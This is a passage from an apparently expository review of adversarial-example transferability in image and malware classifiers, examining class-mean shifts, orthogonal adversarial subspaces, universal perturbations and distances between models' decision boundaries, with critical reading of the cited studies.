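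The vulnerability of the MNIST tree does not reliably indicate how vulnerable trees are in general. In *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (2020), trees and nearest neighbours both resisted targeted examples from a deep network better than an SVM and a linear classifier did. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) compares 100 convolutional networks with 100 random forests (collections of decision trees) as targets for MNIST examples made on one convolutional network, and concludes that transfer is fragile and depends heavily on the local shape of decision boundaries. On loan applications, *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that 86.1% of the changes that reversed a neural network's decision also reversed a random forest's, though these changes were meant to explain decisions and need not have been small.

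### Moving digits towards the other class

Tramèr and colleagues removed the surrogate altogether. They trained several classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, then shifted every 3 towards the average 7 and every 7 towards the average 3. With labels y of +1 and −1, the perturbation is:

r = −ε · y · δ/‖δ‖₂, where δ = ½(mean image of class +1 − mean image of class −1)

With ε set to 4 in ℓ2 norm, the root-mean-square change is about 0.14 per pixel. Some of the shifted images show a faint trace of the other digit, but a person can still read them easily.

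| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Cosine between final weights and class-mean difference | Meets the pseudo-linearity condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

To explain these results, they treat every model as a feature mapping followed by a linear classifier. In a neural network, the mapping is everything before the last layer. Each class then has a mean in feature space as well as in pixel space. The fourth column compares the last layer's weights with the difference between the feature-space means.

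The pseudo-linearity condition requires that when an image moves towards the other class's mean in pixel space, the mapping moves its features mostly towards that class's mean in feature space. The average movement towards that mean must be at least half the distance between the two means, plus (1 − Δ)/Δ times the average sideways movement, where Δ is the cosine in the table. This multiplier is 1 at a cosine of 0.5 and about 0.27 at 0.79.

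Tramèr and colleagues prove that if a model meets this condition and its cosine is well above its error rate, the shift fools it with a probability above zero. The measured drops in accuracy are much larger than this result guarantees. The convolutional network has the highest cosine and so the smallest multiplier, but it does not meet the condition because its earlier layers do not preserve the direction of the shift well enough. It still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits, so the condition is sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

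They also tried the shift on all ten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Accuracy ranged from 2% for the linear model to 66% for the convolutional network. On DREBIN, a dataset of Android applications labelled as malware or benign, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features cut accuracy from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network.

The experiment establishes that very different models can share a harmful direction that comes from the data alone, but the evidence is ambiguous about why they share it. Proponents of the linear account can point out that the deep networks respond to the shift much as a linear model does, while proponents of the feature account can answer that resemblance to the average 7 is a useful pattern, which any accurate model might learn. The direction is also odd for an adversarial example. Tanay and Griffin's nearest centroid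 classifier is easiest to fool in this direction, whereas in their account the smallest perturbations exploit boundaries that tilt away from that classifier's boundary.

### Proofs for simple classifiers

Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2019) prove in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* that some simple classifiers must share adversarial directions. They define an adversarial direction as one in which a long enough step changes a correct prediction, with no limit on the step's length.

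The simplest case is a training set that a flat boundary can separate perfectly. Let w* be the weight vector of the classifier with the widest margin. Standard SVM theory allows w* to be written as a sum of training images xᵢ, multiplied by their labels yᵢ and by non-negative numbers αᵢ, with Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. Take any other linear classifier, with weights w and offset b, that separates the same images with a margin of γ. Then:

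w·w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ γ Σ αᵢ > 0

The second step can include the offset b because Σ αᵢyᵢ is zero. The inequality holds because every training image is on the correct side of the boundary, at least γ away from it. Since w·w* is positive, a step against w* lowers the score of every image in the positive class, and a step along w* raises the score of every image in the negative class. This is true of every classifier that separates the data, regardless of how it was trained.

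The argument also bounds how long the step must be. When the weight vectors have length one, the αᵢ sum to one divided by the widest possible margin. A step is therefore certain to work if it is longer than the image's distance from the classifier's boundary, multiplied by the widest possible margin and divided by the classifier's own margin. For example, if an image lies 2.0 from the boundary of a classifier whose margin is half the widest possible, any step longer than 4.0 is enough. Classifiers with very thin margins may need much longer steps, which could be too large to count as adversarial.

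Charles and colleagues extend the result to two linear classifiers trained on independent samples from the same source, under mild assumptions about their weights and accuracy. With high probability, shifting inputs in a single direction fools both classifiers on a large part of both samples.

Charles and colleagues prove a similar theorem for two-layer networks of rectified linear units in which all the output weights are zero or positive. The images that such a network assigns to the negative class form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. If the network classifies the training data correctly, a line from any negative training image to any positive one leaves this region. A line that leaves a convex region from one starting point also leaves it from every other starting point in the region, if the direction is the same. So for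 every such network, moving any image in the negative class far enough in that direction changes its classification. But the theorem does not establish that small shared perturbations exist, because the step may be as large as one that turns a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 7. They leave limits on perturbation size to later work.

The direction constructed for these networks also fools linear classifiers, but the widest-margin direction need not fool the networks. Charles and colleagues found a similar asymmetry on MNIST. They trained 50 small neural networks and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random digits, and attacked them with PGD at ℓ∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.40. Adversarial examples made for either kind of model fooled other models of that kind. Those made for the networks also fooled SVMs much more often than random perturbations did, but those made for the SVMs fooled networks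 only slightly more often than random perturbations did.

I think this counts against a strong form of the linear account. If a network behaved much like the linear classifier for its data, a perturbation along that classifier's weights should fool it more often than random noise does. Weights peculiar to one SVM don't explain the failure to transfer to networks, since the examples transferred between SVMs trained on different digits. The results are compatible with a weaker form, in which networks respond partly to what a linear model uses and partly to other things. That would explain why some but not all examples transferred from networks to SVMs, and it fits the 45% of maxout errors that the softmax classifier failed to predict.

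### Two pixels that stop transfer

Tramèr and colleagues then asked whether two accurate but vulnerable models must share adversarial examples. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to separate MNIST 3s from 7s. A quadratic model can weight products of two pixels as well as single pixels. Both models exceeded 98% accuracy, and perturbations of ℓ2 length 4 along the input gradient transferred between them at a rate above 60%.

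Tramèr and colleagues next altered two pixels at the centre of each image, allowing negative pixel values. The two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so an exclusive-or (XOR) of the signs identifies the digit.

A linear model cannot use a signal that lies only in the product of two pixels. For example, two pixels might have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. If each sign is equally common, both pixels average zero in 3s and in 7s, so neither is informative alone. A quadratic model can still separate the classes perfectly by giving weight to their product, which is always negative for a 3 and positive for a 7.

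Both retrained models were still easy to fool. Ordinary gradient perturbations fooled the linear model, and changing whether the signs of the central pixels matched fooled the quadratic one. Reversing both signs would not work, because it leaves the pixels' product unchanged. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, so Tramèr and colleagues had to combine the two to fool both models at once.

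The feature account fits this result most directly. The product of the central pixels is a useful, non-robust feature, because it predicts the label perfectly and a small perturbation reverses it. The linear and quadratic models shared adversarial examples while they used similar patterns, and stopped sharing them when one model learned a pattern that the other could not represent.

The linear account can explain why transfer stopped, since the quadratic model no longer resembled a linear one. It less easily explains why the quadratic model remained vulnerable, because that vulnerability depends on a product of two pixels rather than a sum of small effects over hundreds of pixels. Near-linear behaviour is therefore not necessary for adversarial examples, and Tanay and Griffin showed with black-and-white images that it is not sufficient either.

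The boundary and gradient accounts are compatible with the result but do little to predict it. The quadratic model's gradient is presumably large at the two central pixels, where the linear model's is close to zero, so the two gradients should be poorly aligned, as should the boundaries. Neither account explains why the models diverged unless one also considers what the data allowed each model to learn.

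The pseudo-linearity condition also explains why the class-mean shift should stop working on the quadratic model. The two classes have the same average at each of the two central pixels, so the shift changes neither the pixels nor their product. But in feature space, that product is now a large part of the difference between the classes.

This dataset is artificial, with a perfect signal added by hand, so it can't be used to estimate how often real data contain a similar signal. But it does provide a counterexample to the general claim that any two accurate, vulnerable models will share adversarial examples.

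### Classifiers with hand-designed features

Some models do not learn their representations. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, tested targets that use histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed description of an image. The "gradients" are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not derivatives of a loss. HOG divides the image into small cells, counts the edges in each of a few directions, and adjusts the counts for local contrast. An ordinary classifier then takes these counts as input. One might expect such coarse counting to discard a faint perturbation.

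Hsain and colleagues generated FGSM and PGD adversarial examples on VGG16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They tested these examples on nearest neighbours, a decision tree, a linear SVM and a nonlinear SVM, using seven versions of hand-designed HOG features. FGSM reduced the accuracy of these classifiers by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. It reduced the accuracy of AlexNet, another convolutional network, by 14.4%. The paper concludes that hand-designed features offer no inherent protection.

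Much of that drop may have another cause. Hsain and colleagues appear to have measured accuracy on the images they used for training, since they attacked the training set and fitted each classifier to all of it. They also report cross-validation accuracy, which is measured on images held back from training. The table gives both figures for one version of HOG.

| Classifier | Clean, held-back images | Clean, training images | FGSM, 4/255 | FGSM, 8/255 |
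|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 13.9% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 17.7% |
| Curved-boundary SVM | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 13.2% |

A nearest-neighbours classifier has an advantage on its own training images, because the closest stored image is the image itself. Any perturbation, adversarial or random, can remove that advantage. At the smaller budget, 4/255, nearest neighbours did better on attacked training images than on clean images it had not seen. The curved-boundary SVM and the tree ended only two or three points below their accuracy on unseen clean images. The results at this budget are therefore little evidence of adversarial transfer to these three classifiers.

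The linear SVM is the useful case because it had memorised almost nothing, yet its accuracy still fell from about 42% to 27%. At 8/255, the accuracy of all four classifiers fell well below their accuracy on held-back data, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation there. Hsain and colleagues did not test random noise, which might account for some of the remaining drop. They also used only one surrogate and did not repeat the experiment with different random seeds.

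The true size of the perturbations is also uncertain. At 8/255, the reported cosine similarity between original and attacked images averages about 0.83, but changing each pixel by at most 8/255 would leave an ordinary photograph with a similarity above 0.99. Either the perturbations were larger than stated or the similarity was not calculated from raw pixel values.

FGSM did more damage than PGD in every comparison, which Hsain and colleagues call a reversal of the usual order. But FGSM also transferred better to AlexNet in their experiment, so the pattern is not unique to hand-designed features. They suggest that PGD exploits high-level features specific to VGG16, while FGSM disturbs the edges that HOG counts.

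If a noise control does not account for the linear SVM's loss of accuracy, the loss would be hard to explain by linearity in the pixels, because the SVM's score is linear in the edge counts, which are not themselves linear in the pixels. Shared patterns would explain the loss more easily, because edges help to identify objects whether a network learns to detect them or an engineer specifies them in advance.

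## Counting the directions that transfer

The class-mean shift is one harmful direction that very different models share. Tramèr and colleagues also asked how many such directions two networks share at a single image. They reasoned that the spaces of perturbations that fool each network are more likely to overlap if they have many dimensions. Earlier work had shown only that such a space has at least two dimensions. To count the dimensions, they looked for orthogonal perturbations (ones at right angles to one another) that each fool the network on their own.

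### From a rise in loss to a number of directions

Their main method, which they call the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace (GAAS), works as follows:

1. Compute the surrogate's input gradient g at a correctly classified image.
2. Choose γ, a rise in loss that should be enough to cause an error.
3. Treat the loss as linear over the distance of the attack, so that a perturbation r raises it by g·r. A perturbation of ℓ2 length ε then succeeds if its cosine with g is at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖).
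4. Build the largest possible set of orthogonal vectors that all have this cosine with g, and scale each to length ε.
5. Try each vector on the surrogate and count the ones that fool it. The right γ is unknown, so repeat with several values and keep the set with the most successes. Then try the successful vectors on the target.

Step 4 depends on the lemma that, in a space of d dimensions, at most min(⌊1/α²⌋, d) orthogonal unit vectors can each have a cosine of α or more with g. The limit is 25 vectors for α = 0.2 and 44 for α = 0.15.

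The upper limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared cosines between g and any set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so k vectors with cosines of at least α require kα² ≤ 1. Rotating k orthogonal axes together until g points along their diagonal reaches the limit, because each axis then has a cosine of exactly 1/√k with g.

Substituting for α gives a maximum of about (ε‖g‖/γ)² directions. Since γ/‖g‖ is the length of the shortest gradient step that would fool the model, the count is roughly the square of the ratio between the budget ε and that length. Doubling the budget therefore quadruples the count. Tramèr and colleagues mistakenly reverse this relationship in their informal summary, where the number of directions rises with γ and falls with ε.

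### The counts on MNIST and on malware

In the main experiment, the surrogate was a fully connected network with two hidden layers and the target was a similar network with four. The ℓ2 budget was 5, or about 0.18 per pixel. Tramèr and colleagues repeated the GAAS count on two convolutional networks. They also tried two other ways of finding orthogonal perturbations on fully connected networks.

| Networks | Method | Directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target | Transfer rate of a single perturbation |
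|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | GAAS | 44.28 | 24.87 | 94% |
| Fully connected | Convex search | 2.58 | 0.45 | 17% |
| Fully connected | Second-order | 1.00 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Convolutional | GAAS | 15.18 | 2.24 | 69% |

The counts are averages over images, and the most vulnerable image had more than 200 directions under GAAS. Random noise is unlikely to explain these successes, because larger noise caused few errors on the small networks of Szegedy and colleagues.

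The convex search stays within the exactly linear region around an image. After each success, it looks for another perturbation orthogonal to all the earlier ones. It found at least one perturbation for 93% of the images, but for 70% of the images, none of the perturbations it found transferred. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the search on the four-layer network, it found nothing for any image they tested, although a single FGSM step always succeeded. The deeper network's adversarial examples therefore lay outside the linear region around each image. This is further evidence against the strict version of the linear account, but the success of the FGSM step still fits the looser version.

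Tramèr and colleagues used a different method for the yes-or-no features of the DREBIN malware data. They ranked the features by their influence on the network's output and divided the most influential into groups of at most ten. Flipping all the features in a group makes one perturbation, and these perturbations are orthogonal because the groups share no features. For 89% of the applications, at least one group fooled the surrogate. On average, 42 groups did so, and 22 of those also fooled the target. Flipping ten random features caused no more errors than leaving the application unchanged. They did not verify that the altered malware would still work.

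### Many perturbations from one slope

The lemma gives no reason to think that 25 shared directions mean 25 separate weaknesses. Each of the 25 vectors has a cosine of 0.2 with the gradient, so at a budget of 5 each moves the image 1.0 along the gradient and 4.9 perpendicular to it. Under the linear approximation, the perpendicular movement has no effect on the loss. The gradient also lies in the span of the vectors, since their sum points exactly along it.

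A linear classifier has only one harmful direction, along or against its weight vector. Yet if an image lies 1.0 from the boundary and the budget is 5, GAAS will still find 25 orthogonal perturbations that fool the classifier. The parts of these perturbations perpendicular to the gradient are largely arbitrary, because rotating the whole set around the gradient gives another 25 that work equally well.

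The second-order method comes closer to testing for separate weaknesses. It accounts for the curvature of the loss and looks for the best perturbation orthogonal to those already found. Tramèr and colleagues had to replace the surrogate's rectified linear units with smooth ones to have any curvature to measure. The first solution was almost parallel to the gradient, and the best perturbation orthogonal to the gradient did not fool the network. Within this approximation, the network had one harmful direction per image at a budget of 5, though a stronger search might have found others.

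Tramèr and colleagues also sampled random perturbations of length 5 from the span of the vectors they had found. On the fully connected networks, 99% of the samples fooled the surrogate and 89% fooled the target. On the convolutional networks, the figures were 80% and 63%. They conclude that the vectors span a dense subspace of adversarial inputs.

These rates depend on how the signs of the coefficients were chosen, which the paper does not specify. Reversing a perturbation reverses its effect on a linear loss, so if positive and negative coefficients were equally likely, half of the samples would lower the loss. Only about 16% would have a cosine of 1/√k or more with the gradient. A rate of 99% is therefore hard to explain unless most of the coefficients were positive or the loss was far from linear.

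If the coefficients were positive, the high rates are unsurprising, because any positive combination of the vectors has a cosine of at least 1/√k with the gradient, and usually much more. If the coefficients are uniform between 0 and 1, the typical cosine is about 0.87 for any large k, so most samples closely resemble an ordinary gradient step. This would explain why the samples fooled the targets almost as often as a single gradient perturbation transferred: 89% against 94% for the fully connected pair, and 63% against 69% for the convolutional pair. The sampling would then add little evidence that the networks share a large space.

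*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which has the same first author, points out that the harmful perturbations cannot strictly form a subspace, since a subspace includes the zero vector, which leaves the image unchanged. It suggests that they may form a cone whose dimension varies with ε.

The number of directions that transfer also depends on how well the two models' gradients align. If c is the cosine between them, the k vectors have an average cosine of c/√k with the target's gradient. With 25 vectors and a c of 0.4, the average is 0.08, so a step along an average vector must be five times as long as one along the surrogate's gradient to raise the target's loss by the same amount. This may be why single perturbations transferred 69% of the time between the convolutional networks while only about 15% of the orthogonal ones did. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity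 Training* (2019) uses the same connection, penalising alignment between the gradients of an ensemble's members in order to reduce the dimension of the adversarial subspace they share.

The counts show that moving an image a long way at right angles to the gradient often fails to undo the harm done by a short step along it, even on a second network. This fits the looser linear account, and also the boundary account if both networks' boundaries are fairly flat near the image. The counts don't measure how many fragile patterns the networks share, because a single pattern that affects the score linearly could produce dozens of orthogonal perturbations.

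### Larger images and random subspaces

Tramèr and colleagues left open how to build a maximal set under an ℓ∞ budget. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* solves this for certain values of k with regular Hadamard matrices, grids of +1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal and each sum to √k. Each row determines which pixels move with the sign of the gradient and which move against it, and every pixel moves by the full ε. With k = 100, each perturbation moves about 55% of the pixels with the gradient's sign, which is the harmful direction, and 45% against it.

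The paper applies this to 500 ImageNet images at budgets of 4, 10 and 16 pixel levels, with a limit of 100 directions per image. For an ordinary Inception v3 network, it finds more than 50 directions for about 30% of the images. When the same architecture is trained on single-step adversarial examples, about 80% of the images have no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient at the two larger budgets, while most of the others have at least 90.

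An image with a count of zero can still be vulnerable. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 22.0% on unaltered images. A single-step attack with a budget of 16/256 raised this to 26.6% when computed on the network itself, and to 36.3% when computed on Inception v4. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* explains that adversarial training had made the network's gradient a poor guide to where its loss rises. A method that builds all its perturbations around that gradient will miss harmful directions that another model's gradient can reveal.

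Choosing subspaces without using the gradient avoids this problem. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) drew a new random subspace for each image and let PGD change the image only within it. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. The attack's success rate fell substantially only when the subspace had fewer than about 10% of the input dimensions.

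For budgets in an ℓp norm with p above 1, success depended almost entirely on a single quantity:

ε · (m/n)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here m is the dimension of the subspace and n is the dimension of the image. For ℓ2, q is 2, so an attack confined to 1% of the dimensions works about as well as an unrestricted attack with a tenth of the budget. For ℓ∞, q is 1, and the equivalent budget is a hundredth of the original.

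Godfrey and colleagues derive the formula from a linear classifier. Under ℓ2, only the part of the weight vector inside the subspace can help the attacker, and a random subspace contains about √(m/n) of the vector's length. They take the close fit as support for the view that adversarial examples come from locally linear behaviour in high dimensions. But the fit does not clearly favour the linear account over boundary geometry. They report that *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) predicts the same ℓ2 relationship. That paper starts from smooth decision boundaries and bounds how often perturbations in a given subspace can succeed, using the images' margins and the subspace's alignment with the directions perpendicular to the boundary.

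The formula also shows that there is little special about a GAAS subspace of 25 or 44 dimensions. On MNIST, where n is 784, a count of 44 implies that a cosine of about 0.15 with the gradient is enough to fool the network. A random subspace of only 18 dimensions typically contains a vector with that cosine, because √(18/784) is about 0.15. In general, if a model has k orthogonal adversarial perturbations at an image, a typical random subspace of n/k dimensions should also contain an adversarial perturbation. Both k and n/k measure how far the budget exceeds the distance to the boundary. Godfrey and colleagues attacked each model directly, so their results do not show whether a second model would make the same errors.

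### Perturbations from 24 public models

Another approach is to collect perturbations of one image from many models and measure how much they vary. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PUBDEF*, applied 11 attacks to each of 24 public models, giving 264 perturbations per image. They then used principal component analysis to find the orthogonal directions along which these perturbations vary most.

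For models adversarially trained under an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, about 15 components accounted for 90% of the variance in the perturbations. This figure comes from only three CIFAR-10 images and applies to each group of models separately. Each group had only four models, with 11 perturbations per model. Even 44 unrelated perturbations would have needed at most 43 components, and the 11 from one model probably resemble one another. The low dimension may therefore partly reflect the small number of models.

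Averaged over all the CIFAR-10 test images, the cosine similarity between adversarially trained models' perturbations was 0.23 within the ℓ∞ group, 0.24 within the ℓ2 group and 0.17 between the two groups. Among the 12 ordinary models, it was only 0.04. The low figure for ordinary models counts against any claim that their perturbations lie in one small shared subspace. Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that it was lower because the ordinary group had more models and was more diverse.

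The defence by Sitawarin and colleagues gives indirect evidence of a shared structure. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD perturbations from four of the public models, one from each of four training methods. The network classified 90.3% of images correctly under the attacks it had trained on, and 88.6% under the most successful of all 264 attacks. They infer that the transferred perturbations have a low-dimensional structure, so a network can learn to resist the rest from a few examples. But PGD computed directly on the defended network reduced its accuracy to 0%. The network still had harmful directions at nearly every image, but the public models' perturbations mostly missed them. Like the XOR pixels, but with ordinary photographs, this result shows that an accurate but vulnerable model need not share its weaknesses with other models.

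### One perturbation for many images

These counts all concern the directions around a single image. They don't measure how similar the harmful directions are from one image to another, and the dimension across images can differ greatly from the dimension at one image. For example, a linear classifier with two classes can have dozens of orthogonal adversarial perturbations at one image. But the shortest perturbations for all its images lie along the same line, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, so the dimension across images is one.

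A universal perturbation is a single pattern that changes a model's predictions on most images when added to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, computed such patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0–255 pixel scale. On unseen images, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of predictions by the network they were computed on, and between 39.2% and 74.0% of predictions by five other architectures. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53.6% of predictions by every other network.

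To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the shortest perturbation that changed each image's predicted class. This perturbation is perpendicular to the decision boundary, so it gives the boundary's orientation near that image. They scaled these vectors to length one, made them the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much of the set lies along each of a series of orthogonal directions. For the network CaffeNet, the singular values fell much faster than those of random vectors. This suggests that most vectors perpendicular to the boundary lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

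The perturbations tested on new images had ℓ2 length 2,000, about 4% of the length of an average image. A random vector from the subspace spanned by the first 100 singular vectors fooled CaffeNet on nearly 38% of the images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and 85% for the computed universal perturbation. This is better evidence of a shared structure than the GAAS samples, because the same vector, with the same sign, has to work on images that played no part in finding the subspace. The gap between 38% and 85% also shows that directions within the subspace differ greatly in how often they fool the network.

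It is less clear whether different networks share this subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues analysed the perpendiculars for CaffeNet alone, and universal perturbations could transfer between networks whose subspaces overlap only partly. Their transfer table also has no random-noise control at the same ℓ∞ budget. That budget permits an ℓ2 length of up to about 3,900 on a 224 by 224 colour image, while the 10% floor comes from perturbations only half that long.

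The perpendiculars may not be the whole explanation either. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) looks for directions along which the boundary curves towards many images, so that an image can cross it by moving either way. On a small network trained on CIFAR-10, random vectors from a subspace of these directions made it misclassify nearly 85% of unseen images, at a fifth of the length that random noise would need for the same effect. Flat boundaries and a linear loss would not produce this result.

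Studies disagree about whether adversarial training enlarges or shrinks the subspace that perturbations span across images. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that on MNIST, random vectors from the first five singular directions fooled an ordinary model 36% of the time and an adversarially trained model 1.7% of the time. The adversarially trained model's singular values also fell more slowly, which suggests a larger subspace. *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021) reports the opposite on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary ResNet18's perturbations spread over many directions and an adversarially trained one's fell within the first 250 of 3,072. The difference could come from the data or from the training method. Neither study compared the subspaces of two separately trained models, and no measurement on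 a network from 2025 or 2026 was available to settle the disagreement.

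## The distance between two models' decision boundaries

If two networks share many harmful directions at an image, their decision boundaries should lie close together around it. Tramèr and colleagues measured this directly. They moved away from each test image in a straight line and noted where each model's predicted label first changed. They used three kinds of line:

- The adversarial direction points from the image x to an adversarial example computed on the first model.
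- The legitimate direction points to the closest test image with a different label.
- The random direction points to a randomly drawn input that the first model puts in a different class from x.

Each direction d has an ℓ2 length of one. The minimum distance is how far a model's boundary lies along it, and the inter-boundary distance is the gap between two models' boundaries on the same line:

MinDist(f, x) = the smallest t > 0 for which f(x + t·d) ≠ f(x)

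InterDist(f₁, f₂, x) = |MinDist(f₁, x) − MinDist(f₂, x)|

The distance between the two boundaries is an absolute value, so it doesn't show which boundary is further from the input. The gap hinders transfer only when the target's boundary is the further one. The adversarial direction also depends on which model is the surrogate, so swapping surrogate and target can change the result.

### Results on digits and malware

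Tramèr and colleagues compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. They searched along each direction in steps of 0.05 and averaged the distances over the test set. The boundary was closest in the adversarial direction and furthest in the random one. For most pairs of models and most directions, the two models' boundaries were closer to each other than the image was to the first model's boundary. On MNIST, the logistic regression boundary was about 4 from the image in the legitimate direction, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary.

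The same pattern held on the DREBIN malware data. The search there took small steps by giving yes-or-no features fractional values, so most points along the lines do not correspond to apps that could exist.

In the legitimate direction, the gap between two models' boundaries can easily be smaller than the minimum distance even if the boundaries are unrelated. If both models classify both end images correctly, each boundary must fall somewhere between those images. Two points placed independently and at random on a line of length D are on average D/3 apart and D/2 from the start, so the average gap is two thirds of the average distance. The logistic regression gap is much smaller, at less than a quarter of the minimum distance. But two boundaries could also be close because each model puts its boundary near the middle. The adversarial direction is more informative, since no second image forces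 the target's label to change.

The support vector machine was the exception, with much larger inter-boundary distances when it supplied the adversarial direction. Tramèr and colleagues think this is probably because their implementation trains a separate classifier for each digit against all the others, which changes the problem the attack has to solve. They also used a different attack on this model, so the larger distances may reflect the direction of the attack more than the location of the boundaries.

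### Overshooting both boundaries

For two ordinary neural networks on MNIST, the distance from an input to the source model's boundary in the adversarial direction averaged 1.64, and the distance between the two models' boundaries in that direction averaged 0.32. The target's boundary was therefore at most 1.96 away on average. The perturbation had a length of 5, so it typically went far past both boundaries.

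These distances fit the results of Szegedy and colleagues on disjoint training sets. Their smallest perturbations, which barely transferred, were about 1.64 long, while their enlarged ones were much longer than 1.96. They used different networks, so the match is only suggestive.

Tramèr and colleagues then replaced the target with an adversarially trained network. The distance between the boundaries nearly doubled, to 0.63, but adding this to 1.64 gives 2.27, still less than half of the budget. They concluded that adversarial training leaves the boundary in roughly the same place and mainly damages the gradients an attacker would use to find it.

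The calculation uses averages, and an average of 2.27 by itself guarantees only that the target's boundary is within 5 for about 55% of images. The search also stops at the first change of label, and a longer step could carry the image back into the correct class. We still need the measured transfer rate to know how often the overshoot works.

The conclusion about adversarial training does not extend to more recent networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the shortest perturbation that fooled each network, then the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on, up to 50 perturbations. The table gives accuracy after a step of a given ℓ2 length for an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

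| Step length | Ordinary, closest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

Adversarial training clearly moved this boundary outwards. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because Paiton and colleagues looked for each network's closest boundary, while Tramèr and colleagues followed a direction taken from another network. Searches that use a network's own gradients can overestimate the distance when those gradients are a poor guide to the nearest boundary. Still, it would be unwise to extend the 2017 claim from one MNIST network to adversarial training in general.

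Paiton and colleagues also sampled directions between the 50 perturbations. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and slowly as they added dimensions, which counts against the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed. They could report only boundary points with valid pixel values, and found these in at least 40% of the sampled directions for the ordinary network. Training method affected distance and curvature far more than architecture did. But they measured each network separately, and two boundaries can be equally far from an image while lying in different directions.

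### Do separate training runs produce the same boundary?

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared regions instead of single lines. They drew a plane through three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 training images, classified 2,500 points on it with two networks, and measured the share of points that both networks gave the same label. The reproducibility score is the average of that share over 500 such planes. The table compares networks with the same architecture but different random seeds, meaning different starting weights. SGD is the usual training algorithm, and SAM is a variant that favours solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm.

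| Architecture | Reproducibility, SGD | Reproducibility, SGD with SAM | Test accuracy, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 83.7% | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| VGG (convolutional) | 80.9% | 84.2% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer | 75.1% | 75.2% | 75.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 66.5% | 68.1% | 82.0% |

The convolutional networks had very similar decision regions, with or without skip connections. The vision transformer, the MLP-Mixer and a plain fully connected network differed from the convolutional networks and from one another. Low accuracy may explain some of the disagreement but not all of it, since the MLP-Mixer was more accurate than the transformer but less reproducible. Wider convolutional networks tended to be more reproducible, and a network trained to imitate another was usually closer to it than one trained in the ordinary way.

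These scores are weak evidence about the boundary at the scale of an adversarial perturbation, because each plane runs between real photographs and a small adversarial step points almost entirely out of it. Also, as with the legitimate direction, models that label the three photographs correctly already have to agree a good deal.

*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) gives a reason to treat the two scales separately. It trained a student network to imitate two teachers and used the student as a surrogate. The student's boundary enclosed a small, nearly circular region around the image, while the teachers' boundaries enclosed large, irregular ones. Single-step examples from the student transferred well, and PGD examples transferred less well. The paper suggests that the student learned the teachers' initial gradient direction but not their more distant boundaries.

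Distances may also vary between seeds more than the plane scores suggest. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studied certified robustness, where a proof rules out any change of label within a given distance of an input. Across only 10 seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8% and the gap between the best and worst networks was 83%, compared with a gap of 0.5% that it cites for ImageNet accuracy over 50 seeds. Some of this variation could come from how easily the method can prove a network robust, so it is not a direct measure of how much the boundaries move.

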